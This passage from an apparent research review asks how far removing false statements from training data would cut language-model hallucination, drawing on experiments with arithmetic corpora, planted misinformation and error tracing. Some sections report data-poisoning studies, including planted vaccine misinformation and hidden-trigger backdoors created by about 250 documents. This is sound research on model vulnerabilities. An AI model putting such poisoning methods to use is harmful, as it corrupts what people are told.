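Without any false data, the smallest model still gave over a third of the probability to wrong solutions, none of which it had ever seen. It invented these errors because it had not learned the arithmetic well enough. For the largest model, removing the false solutions eliminated nearly all of the probability on wrong ones, which fell from 48.7% to 0.3%. For the smallest it eliminated only a little over half, from 77.7% to 35.9%. The benefit of clean data therefore depended heavily on how well the model could learn the correct rule. (The 64.1% is an average of two training runs, which gave 59.7% and 68.5%.)

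New problems were harder. In a separate experiment, an 86-million-parameter model trained only on correct solutions gave correct solutions 80.9% of the probability on problems it had not seen. The figure rose to 93.1% for a 413-million-parameter model, and to 99.4% for a model of about the same size with a newer design, taken from the Qwen3 family. Better models therefore invented fewer errors, even though the training data was equally clean. However, skill helps with arithmetic because a model that has learned to multiply can work out a product it has never seen, and no amount of skill would let it work out a stranger's birthday.

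### Whether the model can predict the error

"Compression" in the title of Krestnikov's paper refers to an explanation that Krestnikov has now mostly abandoned. A model that learns to predict text well also learns to store it compactly. One correct rule takes less space than thousands of unrelated errors, so a model might favor the correct rule because it is shorter. If so, the more space a false rule takes, the more probability it should lose to the correct one.

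Two tests failed to show this. In the first, the corpus used two false rules, chosen at random for each problem, instead of one. The correct solution then won 79.1% of pairwise comparisons, up from 47.0%, but its share against all the wrong solutions went from 47.9% to 47.8%. In the second, Krestnikov lengthened the table of added amounts. At 86 million parameters, the correct share was 55.6% with 1 entry, 51.9% with 4, 52.6% with 16 and 51.3% with 64, so storing more constants did not put the false rule at a disadvantage. Krestnikov withdrew the earlier conclusions that rested on these comparisons.

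The share did depend on whether the model could predict which wrong answer would appear. Krestnikov used one visible digit of the problem to select which of ten amounts to add, a rule the models could learn. In other corpora, the wrong answer was chosen at random or by a calculation too complicated for the models to learn. Krestnikov tested models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters on new problems, counting the same set of about 17 possible wrong answers per problem in every case except the single false rule.

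| How the corpus chose the wrong answer | Correct share across model sizes |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| By a calculation the models could not learn | 53.2–56.1% |
| By one false rule for every problem | 49.3–50.7% |
| By one digit of the problem | 43.1–44.7% |
| No wrong answers in the corpus | 96.4–99.0% |

Fixing an error in advance was therefore not enough to make it competitive. The complicated calculation always gives the same wrong answer to a given problem, but because the models could not work it out, it had the same effect as a random choice. When the selection depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn than one, the correct share was between 47.6% and 49.2%.

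With one digit, as Krestnikov points out, the models may have become less certain of the arithmetic instead of adopting the false rule. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer was still nearly twice as probable as the wrong answer that the digit selected. That wrong answer had roughly a quarter of the probability, and other wrong answers, which the false rule would not have given for that problem, had about a third. The corpora also contained different problems, so the models may have learned arithmetic less well in one case than in the other.

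The one clear exception to the pattern was the table with a single entry. Its false rule always added the same amount to the first product, so it was completely consistent, but the correct solution still held 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. Unlike the main false rules, this one changed only the first multiplication and left the rest of the derivation correct. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for why that would matter, so it is unclear which consistent errors a model will resist.

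In these experiments, random errors lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 40 percentage points compared with a corpus that had no errors, and predictable errors lowered it by a little over 50. These results contradict the claim, sometimes made, that random errors are harmless because they cancel out.

### Changing the ratio and the kind of text

A corpus rarely has exactly one wrong answer for every right one. On a somewhat wider set of problems, models with 86 million parameters gave correct solutions 56.3% of the probability when trained with one random error per correct solution, 44.9% with two and 36.1% with four. Copying the frequencies would have given 50%, 33.3% and 20%. The advantage of the correct solution over its frequency did not shrink as errors increased, which resembles the tolerance that Rolnick and colleagues found in image classifiers. But the total probability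 of wrong solutions still rose from 44% to 64%, and that total affects people who use the model.

When the errors were consistent, the model's preference depended much more on which solution was in the majority. A 3.5-million-parameter model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the training solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. A pairwise comparison is fair here because there is only one possible wrong solution. Removing a fairly small number of false statements could therefore change which answer the model favors when the split is nearly even, but would do much less when false statements are a large majority.

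Krestnikov also tried ordinary prose, using 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs. Half of the training text had its names replaced consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". On new paragraphs, the models assigned the true version a higher probability in 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs, so they did not filter out this consistent falsehood either. With random replacements, the figure was about 70%, but this is almost meaningless because a paragraph has so many possible random versions that a model that only copied frequencies would assign the true one a higher probability nearly every time.

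In another test, the models wrote out solutions to 500 mathematics problems, always choosing the most probable next character, and software checked the answers. At 86 million parameters, the model trained with random errors got 52.8% right and the one trained with consistent errors got 35.5%. The gap was 10 points for the smallest models and 17 for the largest. The example with the ten labels would lead us to expect this, because random errors spread the probability of error across many wrong answers, often leaving the right one as the most probable. The test included no model trained on clean data, so it doesn't show how many of the wrong answers cleaning would have prevented. Neither model solved any multi-step arithmetic problems, which may well have been too hard for them whatever data they were trained on.

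Krestnikov's findings are hard to apply to a commercial chatbot. Half the solutions were wrong in most of the experiments, whereas the estimate for contradictions in Wikipedia was about 3% of facts. The main models were tiny by current standards and trained for only 5,000 steps. The largest model, with 3.08 billion parameters, was trained on less than half of its corpus. The main results come from problems in the training data. On new problems, the advantage of correct answers over random errors was clear only for the Qwen3 design, and a 413-million-parameter model of the older design had a correct share of just 51.2%. The lack of preference for correct answers over most of the consistent errors is the sturdier result, since it held for both designs, at every size, and for mathematics and Wikipedia text.

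### Random garbage in web text

Web corpora also contain meaningless text, such as pages that a scraper decoded wrongly. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, added random tokens to a web corpus and trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on it. The average penalty on clean text rose by only 0.2% when random tokens made up 5% of the data, and by about 1% when they made up 20%.

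Their explanation is that garbage and normal text never share a context. A model can learn to predict more nonsense after a string of nonsense without changing what it predicts after an English sentence, much as a bilingual model can learn French without getting worse at English. Rolnick and colleagues had seen something similar with images, where adding pictures of pure static with random labels did not lower accuracy. True and false statements, however, can share a context. "People who crack their knuckles may develop" can begin a sentence that asserts the myth or one that dismisses it, so learning one continuation makes the other less likely. The small effect of garbage is therefore weak evidence that falsehoods do little harm.

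A model whose penalty rises only slightly may still do worse at other tasks. Ru and colleagues tested their models on four text-classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. The model trained with 20% evenly distributed garbage had an average accuracy of 71.3%, compared with 71.2% for the one trained on clean data. With 5% garbage drawn mostly from a narrow range of tokens, accuracy fell to 69.8%, even though that model had a lower penalty on clean text than the one trained with 5% evenly distributed garbage. The drop disappeared when the researchers used a slightly more complex classifier on top of the same model, so it may not mean much. None of the four tasks measured how often a model states falsehoods.

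Concentrated garbage can also make training fail. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) inserted random tokens into clean text and repeated each training run 20 times. Runs collapsed more often when the garbage used only a few different tokens, as strings of digits and letters on real web pages do, and when the model had more layers. When garbage drawn from five tokens made up 5% of the data, 15% of the runs of a 35-layer model with 2.5 billion parameters collapsed, while no run on clean data did. This is a good reason to remove garbage from a corpus, but a collapse is visible in the loss during training, so it has little to do with why finished models confabulate.

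## Planted medical misinformation and other false facts

Several research groups have planted false statements about particular subjects in training text and compared the resulting model with one trained without them. The difference between the two models measures the benefit of removing all the planted text and nothing else.

### Vaccine misinformation in The Pile

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, worked with The Pile, a popular dataset for training language models, and chose 60 medical topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. According to TechSpot, The Pile contained over 14 million references to these topics, in about 4.5% of its documents. The dataset includes curated sources such as PubMed, but Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*,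 report that about 27% of its medical concepts came from unmoderated web sources.

Alber and colleagues replaced some of the text with false medical articles and trained models on the result. In the first experiments they replaced 0.5% or 1%, apparently of only the text on one of the three fields. The models then produced more misinformation on the targeted topics and more harmful content on medical subjects that the planted articles did not cover. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, note that the clinical reviewers who judged harm did not know which model had written each passage.

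The researchers then reduced the planted text to one million tokens of vaccine misinformation in 100 billion, or 0.001%, which took about 2,000 articles. Tangermann, in *Poison the AI Well*, quotes their result as "a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content". Neither Tangermann nor Artsi and colleagues say whether the increase is relative or in percentage points. TechSpot reports that over 7% of answers contained incorrect information at this level. If both figures describe the same models, a relative increase would mean the rate rose from about 6.7% to 7%, and removing the planted articles would prevent fewer than one in twenty of the wrong answers. An increase of 4.8 percentage points would mean the rate rose from about 2.2% to 7%, and removing the articles would prevent about two in three.

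The altered models did as well as the unaltered ones on all five medical benchmarks that Alber and colleagues used. A smaller experiment by Tian and Rizoiu helps to explain this. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on text that put the spleen on the wrong side of the body, and it gave the wrong side on all 12 test questions. On MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, it scored 69.3%, against 69.6% for a model trained on matching true text. Only six of those questions mention the spleen. Both models scored about eight points below the original model, so if the researchers had compared only with the original, they could have mistaken damage from the extra training for an effect of the falsehoods. A benchmark this broad would be just as unlikely to show the benefit of removing a few falsehoods.

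TechSpot reports that instructions in the prompt and later fine-tuning did little to repair the models. Alber and colleagues had more success checking the models' output against a database of known medical relationships, which caught 91.9% of the harmful content.

### Share of the topic and share of the corpus

A share of 0.001% sounds too small to matter, but most of a corpus has no bearing on what a model learns about vaccines. The more relevant number is the share of statements on the same topic that are false:

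topic share = corpus share of the planted text / corpus share of all text on the topic

If 60 topics take up 4.5% of The Pile, an average topic takes up 0.075%. Planted text that makes up 0.001% of the corpus is then about 1.3% of the text on that topic. This is a rough estimate. The share would be lower for vaccines if they are a larger topic than average, as they may be. It would be higher if we left out the many documents that mention a topic without contradicting the planted claim.

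The same number of false documents has much more effect on an obscure topic than on a widely covered one. Suppose that 40 documents in a corpus of 100 million state the dose of a rarely used drug. Thirty-six give the right dose, and the other four each give a different wrong one. Someone then adds 40 documents that all give the same wrong dose. These make up 0.00004% of the corpus but half of the documents that state a dose for the drug. If the drug had 40,000 documents instead, the added ones would make up 0.1%. The table shows the probabilities for a model that gives each of the rare drug's doses as often as it appears in the corpus.

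| Documents on the rare drug's dose | Right dose | Most common wrong dose | All wrong doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 right, 4 different mistakes | 90% | 2.5% | 10% |
| The same, plus 40 planted documents | 45% | 50% | 55% |
| Only the 36 right documents | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Because the planted documents all agree, their dose becomes the most probable answer, which four scattered mistakes could never do.

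Experiments on hidden triggers, which are phrases that make a model behave in a certain way whenever they appear in the prompt, fit this account. heise's *Data Poison in LLMs* describes experiments in which 250 documents were enough to create a trigger in every model tested, regardless of the size of the model or its training set. For a model with 13 billion parameters, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. This is probably because a phrase invented for the purpose occurs nowhere else, so adding clean text does not dilute the association. False facts about vaccines or capital cities compete with true statements, so we can't infer from these experiments how many documents it would take to plant them.

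### How false answers rise with the topic share

Two studies varied the topic share directly through continued pretraining, which means training an already pretrained model further on new text. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) paired each of 52 well-established facts with a plausible falsehood, such as that the fastest animal is the tiger rather than the cheetah. They wrote out both versions in styles such as those of encyclopedias, news reports and forums, and trained four models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters only on these texts. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on 465 true statements about each of 43 capital cities, and added up to 1,000 false ones for each of 11 countries, such as that the capital of France is Berlin.

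| Experiment | Share of statements on the fact that were false | False answers |
|---|---|---|
| Churina and colleagues | 10% | 5–9% |
| Churina and colleagues | 50% | 27–33% |
| Churina and colleagues | 90–100% | 55–64% |
| Tian and Rizoiu, two smallest models | 52% | 54.5% |
| Tian and Rizoiu, two smallest models | 68% | 100% |

(The abstract of *Layer of Truth* gives "over 55%" for the whole range from 50% upward, which conflicts with the paper's detailed results.)

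The two studies counted false answers differently. Churina and colleagues let the models answer freely, and 25–35% of the answers matched neither version, so roughly 40% were still correct when true and false statements were equally common. Tian and Rizoiu compared only the true and the planted capital and recorded which one the model rated higher. This count can jump from about half to 100% while the underlying probabilities change much less. In their 0.5-billion-parameter model, the planted capital's share of the two capitals' combined probability, adjusted for length, rose from 17% when 18% of the statements were false to 61% when 68% were. The model therefore followed the frequencies fairly closely, as Krestnikov's models did with consistent errors.

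A model can also keep answering correctly after false statements have removed most of its preference for the true answer. At 500 false statements per country, the smallest model still passed the test on some facts. For those facts, the true capital had been about 100 million times as probable per token as the planted one after truthful training, but was now only about 1.2 times as probable. Churina and colleagues likewise found that answers flipped suddenly after long stretches of training with no apparent change.

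The low end of the range matters most for cleaning, because falsehoods are usually a minority. When 10% of the statements about a fact were false, removing them could have lowered the rate of false answers by at most 5 to 9 percentage points. The rate would fall by a similar or larger amount with each further 10-point cut in the false share only if that share started high, as it might for a myth that few pages refute.

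Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, varied the number of false documents per fact while trying to train a model to accept any claim in a specially marked part of its prompt. They put the false fact in that marked part, before every training document. After training Qwen3-8B on documents about 40 false facts, they tested it with other false facts in the prompt. The model used these as its own knowledge, without citing the prompt, in 8% of responses before training, 21% after training on one document per fact, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500. Because the model had never seen the test facts in training, these figures measure its general tendency to go along with the prompt and provide little evidence about how many documents it takes to plant a fact.

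In a check more relevant to cleaning, the researchers left the marked part out of the prompt. The model then accepted the false facts no more often than before training, provided that they had trained it in small enough steps. With larger steps, it accepted them even without the marker. So a model can sometimes learn false documents as text that belongs to a certain context, much as it can learn garbage without getting worse at English, though false web pages seldom have such a clear marker.

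### Reversed questions and later decisions

People rarely ask a model for a planted fact in the words of the training text. In one run, Tian and Rizoiu trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 800 false statements about each of the 11 countries, leaving out the true ones. The model then gave the planted capital for all 55 prompts, including 11 that supplied the right answer. But on reversed questions, which start from the city, it gave the true answer in 10 of 11 cases, and it rejected all 11 false statements when asked to judge them. There was no matching model trained on true statements, so it is unclear how much these results show, but the training had not replaced all of the model's earlier information about these cities.

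Tian and Rizoiu used a guessing game to test whether planted facts affect a model's decisions. The game has eight city cards, including a country's true capital and the false one planted in training. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions about whether the capital is one of four named cities, and a fixed rule picks the card that best fits the answers. They tested eight models, the largest with 48 billion parameters, after training with 1,000 false statements per country. When asked directly, the models preferred the planted capital 96 to 100% of the time. In the game, the rule picked the planted capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did after training on true statements.

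The game nevertheless went worse than those figures suggest, because planted falsehoods led models to invent errors as well as copy them. Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, led to the right card in 88.1% of games after training on true statements and 61.7% after training on false ones, a drop of 26 points, while picks of the planted capital rose by only 10 points. The other lost games ended on a third city. If some answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the card that fits best overall may be Madrid, although no training text placed the capital of France there. Churina and colleagues found something similar when they asked models to justify planted answers. A model that had learned the wrong atomic number for helium explained that helium has four protons (it has two).

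### What the experiments imply about removal

Planted errors are denser and more uniform than ordinary ones, so these curves are a poor guide to how much removing errors from an ordinary corpus would help. In the example of the rare drug, removing the 40 planted documents lowers the probability of a wrong dose by 45 percentage points and changes the most probable answer. Removing the four ordinary mistakes lowers it by 10 percentage points and leaves the most probable answer unchanged, because it was already right. Popular myths are the ordinary errors that most resemble planted ones.

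Alber and colleagues' unaltered models also learned from whatever misinformation The Pile already contained. Their experiment therefore measures the harm of adding a little more. Finding out how much better a model would be without the existing misinformation would require removing it and training again.

In the capital-city experiments, the comparison models received extra true statements in place of the false ones, and in *Layer of Truth* a lower share of false statements also meant more true ones. The curves therefore show the benefit of correcting errors, and deleting them would probably help less. The falsehoods also came at the end of training, where they may have had more influence than if they had been scattered through pretraining.

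Leaving the falsehoods out of later training does not undo them. Tian and Rizoiu trained their altered models further on text that did not mention the countries in question, and the number of prompts answered with the planted capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the true capitals restored the direct answers. But in one experiment, where false statements had replaced all the true ones, the game then reached the right card only 10.8% of the time. The rate was 88.4% for models that had received the same further training but had never seen the falsehoods, and 82.7% for corrected models whose earlier data had kept the true statements alongside the false ones.

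Tian and Rizoiu also compared deletion with correction, using real Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts falsely claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had taken legal action against 183 people for various offences and charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on text containing the false posts, corrected versions, or unrelated text in their place. The false passages made up 1.76% of the training tokens.

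| Training text | Answers that asserted arson arrests | Counts of people charged that were far too high |
|---|---|---|
| False posts | 15 of 36 | 86 of 96 |
| Posts deleted | 1 of 36 | 68 of 96 |
| Posts corrected | 3 of 36 | 48 of 96 |

The last column comes from separate questions about how many people had been charged over deliberately lit fires. The researchers checked each of 48 replies against two limits, 50 and 100, both well above the true figure of 24. Deletion removed the arson story about as well as correction did, but it reduced inflated counts less than half as much, because a model that had seen no posts still gave a number when asked, often 133. All three versions of the training text included a true statement about the 183 people, which may have pushed the guesses up. Each version had only three training runs. Even the models trained on corrected posts never gave the right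 number at the end of training.

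## Tracing false outputs back to the training text

Researchers know the source of a falsehood they planted in the training text, but to find the source of an ordinary false answer, they have to search that text. In *HALOGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) gave 10,923 prompts to 14 language models, broke the roughly 150,000 responses into individual claims, and automatically checked each claim against a reference, such as an index of software packages. They then searched large collections of web text for samples of the false claims. The results give rough estimates of b, the share of false answers copied from the training data. Together, b and the overall error rate h limit how many false answers cleaning the data can directly remove.

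They sorted errors into three types:

- Type A: the training text contained the correct fact, but the model got it wrong anyway.
- Type B: the training text contained the false claim, or a statement that becomes false outside its original context.
- Type C: the training text contained neither, and the model over-generalized.

Type B roughly corresponds to copied errors, and types A and C to invented ones. But type B also includes errors a model makes by misapplying true statements, and removing falsehoods would leave those statements in place. An error can also be both A and B. For example, a corpus might contain news articles saying that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and conspiracy websites saying he was born in Kenya. A model that answers "Kenya" has copied an error even though the right answer was also in the corpus.

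### Invented software packages

Python programs load ready-made code by naming a package. The researchers asked models to solve 1,085 programming problems and checked whether each package the programs loaded was listed in the Python Package Index, the main public catalogue. They counted unlisted names as hallucinations and searched web text for them. The last column below multiplies the share of packages that were hallucinated by the share of hallucinated names found in the text.

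| Model | Hallucinated packages | Hallucinated names found in web text | Apparent ceiling on the gain from cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 6% | 28 of 73 (38%) | 2.3 points |
| Llama 2 7B | 6% | 23 of 53 (43%) | 2.6 points |
| Llama 2 13B | 7% | 26 of 58 (45%) | 3.1 points |
| Llama 2 70B | 6% | 31 of 61 (51%) | 3.0 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 18 of 30 (60%) | 3.0 points |
| Llama 3 70B | 6% | 21 of 29 (72%) | 4.3 points |
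| GPT-3.5 | 6% | 16 of 38 (42%) | 2.5 points |
| GPT-4 | 4% | 13 of 25 (52%) | 2.1 points |

(The search counted each name once, however often a model used it, so these ceilings are approximate.)

Ravichander and colleagues read matching training documents for five packages per model and found mostly innocent explanations for the false package names. Some names referred to a file inside the programmer's own project. Others were a class or function within a real package, came from a program in another language, or belonged to a package that had since become obsolete. A fact-checker would rightly keep nearly all of these documents, because the code in them was correct in its original context. Cleaning would therefore probably remove fewer package errors than the matches suggest at face value, which is over a third of OLMo's and nearly three quarters of Llama 3 70B's.

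Some of the "hallucinations" may not be mistakes. The catalogue lists one popular package as "djangorestframework", but programmers load it as "rest_framework", so the automatic check counted "rest_framework" as hallucinated. Other names on the list, such as "my_class" and "your_module", look like placeholders for the user to fill in. I therefore expect the true ceiling for this task to be close to zero, although nobody has classified all the matches.

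### Impossible meetings, senators and summaries

Another set of prompts asked about meetings that could not have happened, such as "the famous meeting between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt". Watt died 25 years before Nietzsche was born. OLMo accepted the false premise in 66% of these prompts, Llama 2 13B in 27% and Llama 3 8B in 7%. For 100 such answers from each model, the researchers searched for any document that named both people. They found few, even though the search would also count documents that named both people without claiming that they met. Since so few of the false answers could be traced to the training text, even perfect cleaning would leave OLMo's 66% almost unchanged. The other two sizes of Llama 2 accepted none of the meetings, although all three sizes were trained on the same pretraining text, so falsehoods in that text can hardly explain the difference.

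For the senator questions, the researchers asked models whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, choosing combinations for which the answer was always no. Models often named a senator anyway and misstated that person's education. The web text used to train the Llama models commonly included a Wikipedia article with the senator's correct education. The published error rates combine these questions with others about prime numbers and flight routes, so they can't provide a numerical ceiling for the senator questions alone. But deleting falsehoods would not help a model that fails to use a correct answer in its training text, unless the text also contained a competing false one.

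A model summarizing an article is given the facts. Ravichander and colleagues read 100 unsupported statements from the better summarizing models, which made such statements at rates of 2% to 9%. In 83 cases the model had misstated the supplied article, for example by attaching an action to the wrong person, and in 17 it had added something from outside. If all 17 were falsehoods copied from training data, cleaning that data could lower a 9% error rate by at most 1.5 percentage points. OLMo added outside information more often, in 46% of a separate set of 50 errors. For each added fact they could look up, the researchers read ten relevant documents from OLMo's training data and found no support for it.

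They also had models rewrite text in simpler language and found that 65% of the hallucinated terms they could check appeared somewhere in the pretraining data. This is very weak evidence of copying, because a word can appear in millions of documents that don't make the claim in question.

None of these traced errors came from questions about popular myths, where copying is most likely. The low values of b therefore apply to invented meetings and misread articles, and would probably be too low for questions about myths, such as those about cracking knuckles.

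### What a search can miss

Finding a false claim in the training text doesn't show that it caused the output. The model might have made the same error anyway, since it evidently produces many false claims that appear nowhere in that text. Proving the cause would require removing the documents that contain the claim and retraining the model, and Ravichander and colleagues leave such tests to future work.

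Most of the searches also used a substitute for the model's training data. Of the eight models in the package table, only OLMo has public training data. For the others, the researchers searched C4 or OpenWebText, two public collections of web pages that probably overlap with the training data. A false claim missing from C4 may still have been in the much larger corpus used to train Llama 3, so researchers who rely on these searches can mistake a copied error for an invented one.

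Searching for exact wording also misses some relevant text and matches some unrelated text. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) tried several ways to estimate how often academic papers appear in web text. Counts in two open corpora changed with minor differences in capitalization and punctuation. Google returned 49.3 million results for an uncited paper called "Is this tragic or comic" because its short title matched many unrelated pages.

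Searching for specific claims also misses habits a model learns from many examples. One such habit is naming a critic, which Ladhak and colleagues weakened by deleting training summaries. Tracing can therefore underestimate the total benefit of cleaning, even if it correctly measures how often a model copies a false statement.

Finally, some models, including those that Atmakuru and Goyal studied, learn falsehoods from their own reasoning in later training. A search of the web cannot find these falsehoods, so it would classify them as type C.

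### False answers built from true text

Research on OLMo and its successor can use the models' actual training data instead of a stand-in corpus. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write multiple-choice questions about passages in OLMo 2's training data. The 7-billion-parameter version correctly answered 70% of the questions from web pages and 76% of those from academic papers. The 32-billion-parameter version got 80% and 83%. So even the larger model got about one in five questions wrong, although its training data included passages containing the answers. Some of those errors could repeat contradictory passages elsewhere in the data, but contradictions would have to be far more common than they are in Wikipedia to account for most of the errors.

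The models scored only 33% to 44% on questions about events after their training data ended. The gap between these scores and those on facts the models had seen exaggerates the effect of having seen a fact, because the researchers removed questions that any of the models could answer without the multiple choices. Ye and colleagues also found that a simple classifier using the models' internal activations scored 84% on rare facts, but the models stated those facts correctly only 54% of the time. The models apparently store some facts they fail to retrieve.

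Zhong and colleagues found something similar when they asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 who wrote each of 9,108 papers. The error rate, which counts both invented and omitted authors, was above 98% for rarely cited papers and below 37% for highly cited ones. A multiple-choice test suggested that in most failures the models had learned the authors but failed to retrieve them. Reference lists contain misspelled names, but they rarely attribute a paper to entirely different people, so correcting the lists would probably prevent very few of these errors.

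Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, offer an explanation of how true text can lead to a false answer. Asked for a successful singer born in New York whose name starts with "El", a model may say Elton John, who was born in England, when Elvis Crespo would be correct. Adding that the singer never watched *The Lion King* makes "Elton John" more likely still, because he wrote songs for the film. Sun and colleagues measure the pull of a group of words s on an output o as

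Ψ(o, s) = log [P(o appears in the output, given that s appears in the prompt) / P(o appears in the output)]

Suppose "Elton John" appears in 1% of outputs overall and in 5% of those whose prompt mentions the film. Then Ψ is log 5, or about 1.6. In their simplified account, the model errs when the associations favoring the false answer outweigh those favoring the right one. They traced such associations to statements in OLMo's training data, which can all be true. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) reports an experiment with small models trained from scratch. Each tenfold increase in the relative popularity of the competing knowledge raised the models' hallucination rate by about the same number of percentage points.

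The form of models' mistakes is further, weaker evidence. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, sorted 234 corrections from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. Of the 79 errors in numbers, 26 had the wrong number of digits (such as 2 tons for 20,000 tons) or the wrong unit or period. Another 23 corrections fixed a wrong character that sounds the same as the right one. They found only one error of any of these kinds among 620 false answers in two hallucination datasets. The models' wrong numbers usually had the right number of digits, and their wrong names were often of the right type, such as a different Japanese prime minister.

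That looks more like guessing than copying. However, 375 of the 620 answers came from a dataset of deliberately induced hallucinations, which may differ from spontaneous ones. A newspaper's slip is also a random error that correct reports elsewhere would outweigh, so we can't infer from its absence in model output whether models copy more consistent errors.

### How often training text is wrong

There is no good estimate of how many factual statements in a general web corpus are false. Audits have mostly looked for other problems. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025) cites findings that 2% to 6% of pages in Common Crawl contain hate speech and about 2% contain sexually explicit material. In *AutoData* (2026), Meng, Srikanth and colleagues had a language model count incorrect factual claims in part of a 400-billion-token web corpus, but they used the counts to help select training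 text, not to estimate the corpus's accuracy.

The best measurement comes from *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, which sampled 700 individual facts from English Wikipedia and used a language model with a search tool to look for contradictions. The model flagged 44 facts and people confirmed 23, so an estimated 3.3% of facts are contradicted elsewhere in Wikipedia. For example, the article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer implied that Lúcio Costa was 29 in 1936, but Costa's own article gave a birth date that made him 34. The search may have missed other contradictions, so 3.3% is a minimum for contradictory facts, though not for false ones.

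Machine-written training data can have a much higher error rate. In *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025), a language model judged 40 answers from a fine-tuning dataset and found a clear factual error in 11 of them, or 27.5%. The sample was small, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 16% to 43%, and nobody checked the model's individual verdicts.

This rate counts answers, whereas the Wikipedia estimate counts facts. If each answer contained ten facts, and each fact had an independent 3.2% chance of being wrong, the share of answers with at least one error would be

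1 − (1 − 0.032)^10 ≈ 28%

Two sources could therefore be equally accurate even though one appears to have eight times the error rate of the other.

Measuring the errors in a web corpus more accurately would require a reliable way to detect them, and so would cleaning the corpus. Iwamoto and colleagues inserted realistic human errors into newspaper articles and asked language models to find them. GPT-5.4 had an F1 score of only 52%, which combines the share of flagged words that were wrong with the share of wrong words that the model flagged. A perfect detector would score 100%.

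### How often current models are wrong

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a closed-book test, meaning that models answer from memory without searching the web. It covers subjects such as law, health and software engineering. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly, the highest share of any model. Its net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67, so it answers about 12% of the questions incorrectly. On the remaining 9%, it abstains or gives a partial answer.

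The test's "hallucination rate" is a different number:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

For Claude Fable 5.2, this rate is 12/21, or about 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, 4%. A low rate means that a model seldom gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one, but it doesn't measure how much the model knows. LFM3-1.7B, for example, is a very small model and has a rate of 8%. The 12% is more useful than the 57% for judging how many false answers people receive.

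These results have changed quickly. When the test launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models gave only slightly more right answers than wrong ones. In its later ranking, Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 43, which means it answered 24% incorrectly. The company has since removed questions that had become too easy, so earlier and later scores are hard to compare.

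### Why the two rates cannot be compared directly

About 3% of facts in Wikipedia are contradicted and 12% of a leading model's answers are wrong, but this doesn't show that bad data explain about a quarter of the errors, because the two rates describe different sets of facts. Wikipedia's rate is an average over the whole encyclopedia, whereas the model's comes from a benchmark of deliberately difficult questions. Training also gives sources unequal weight, since developers can repeat a trusted source several times and a popular fact appears on many pages.

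Suppose that 3% of the statements in a corpus are false, both for well-known facts and for obscure ones that appear only once. A model answers every question about well-known facts correctly because the true statements outnumber the false ones. For every 100 obscure facts, it repeats the corpus's statement about 40 and guesses wrongly about the other 60. On average, 1.2 of the 40 repeated statements are false, so the model gives 61.2 wrong answers. Correcting every false statement in the corpus would lower the error rate on obscure facts only from 61.2% to 60%, and the rate on well-known facts would stay at 0%.

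A benchmark's reference answers can also be wrong. The Wikipedia researchers found that 4.0% of the answers in AmbigQA, a widely used set of questions, contradicted other text in Wikipedia, as did 7.3% of the claims marked as supported in FEVEROUS, a fact-checking dataset. A model that agrees with the contradicting text is marked wrong, even if that text is correct. If a model already answers most questions correctly, a few percent of bad reference answers could account for a substantial part of its apparent errors.

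To find b for a leading model, researchers would have to check each of its false answers against its training text. Outsiders cannot do this while the companies keep that text private.

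## Errors that remain when every training fact is true

Without the missing training text, researchers can still use theory to work out how often a model must be wrong even if its training corpus contains no false statements. The model invents every such error, so cleaning the corpus could not remove it. Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum rate for these errors by comparing the task of producing true statements with the task of telling true statements from false ones.

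### Using a language model to judge statements

Every plausible statement of a given kind belongs either to a set V of valid statements or to a set E of errors. A language model gives each statement a probability. Its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to the statements in E.

Kalai and colleagues call the second task Is-It-Valid. A classifier receives one statement at a time and decides whether it is valid. Half of the statements come from the same source as the training text, which is all true, and the other half are errors drawn from E with equal probability. The share of wrong decisions is err_iiv.

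Any language model can do this job with a simple rule, which is to accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and to reject it otherwise. The model's two error rates then satisfy

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

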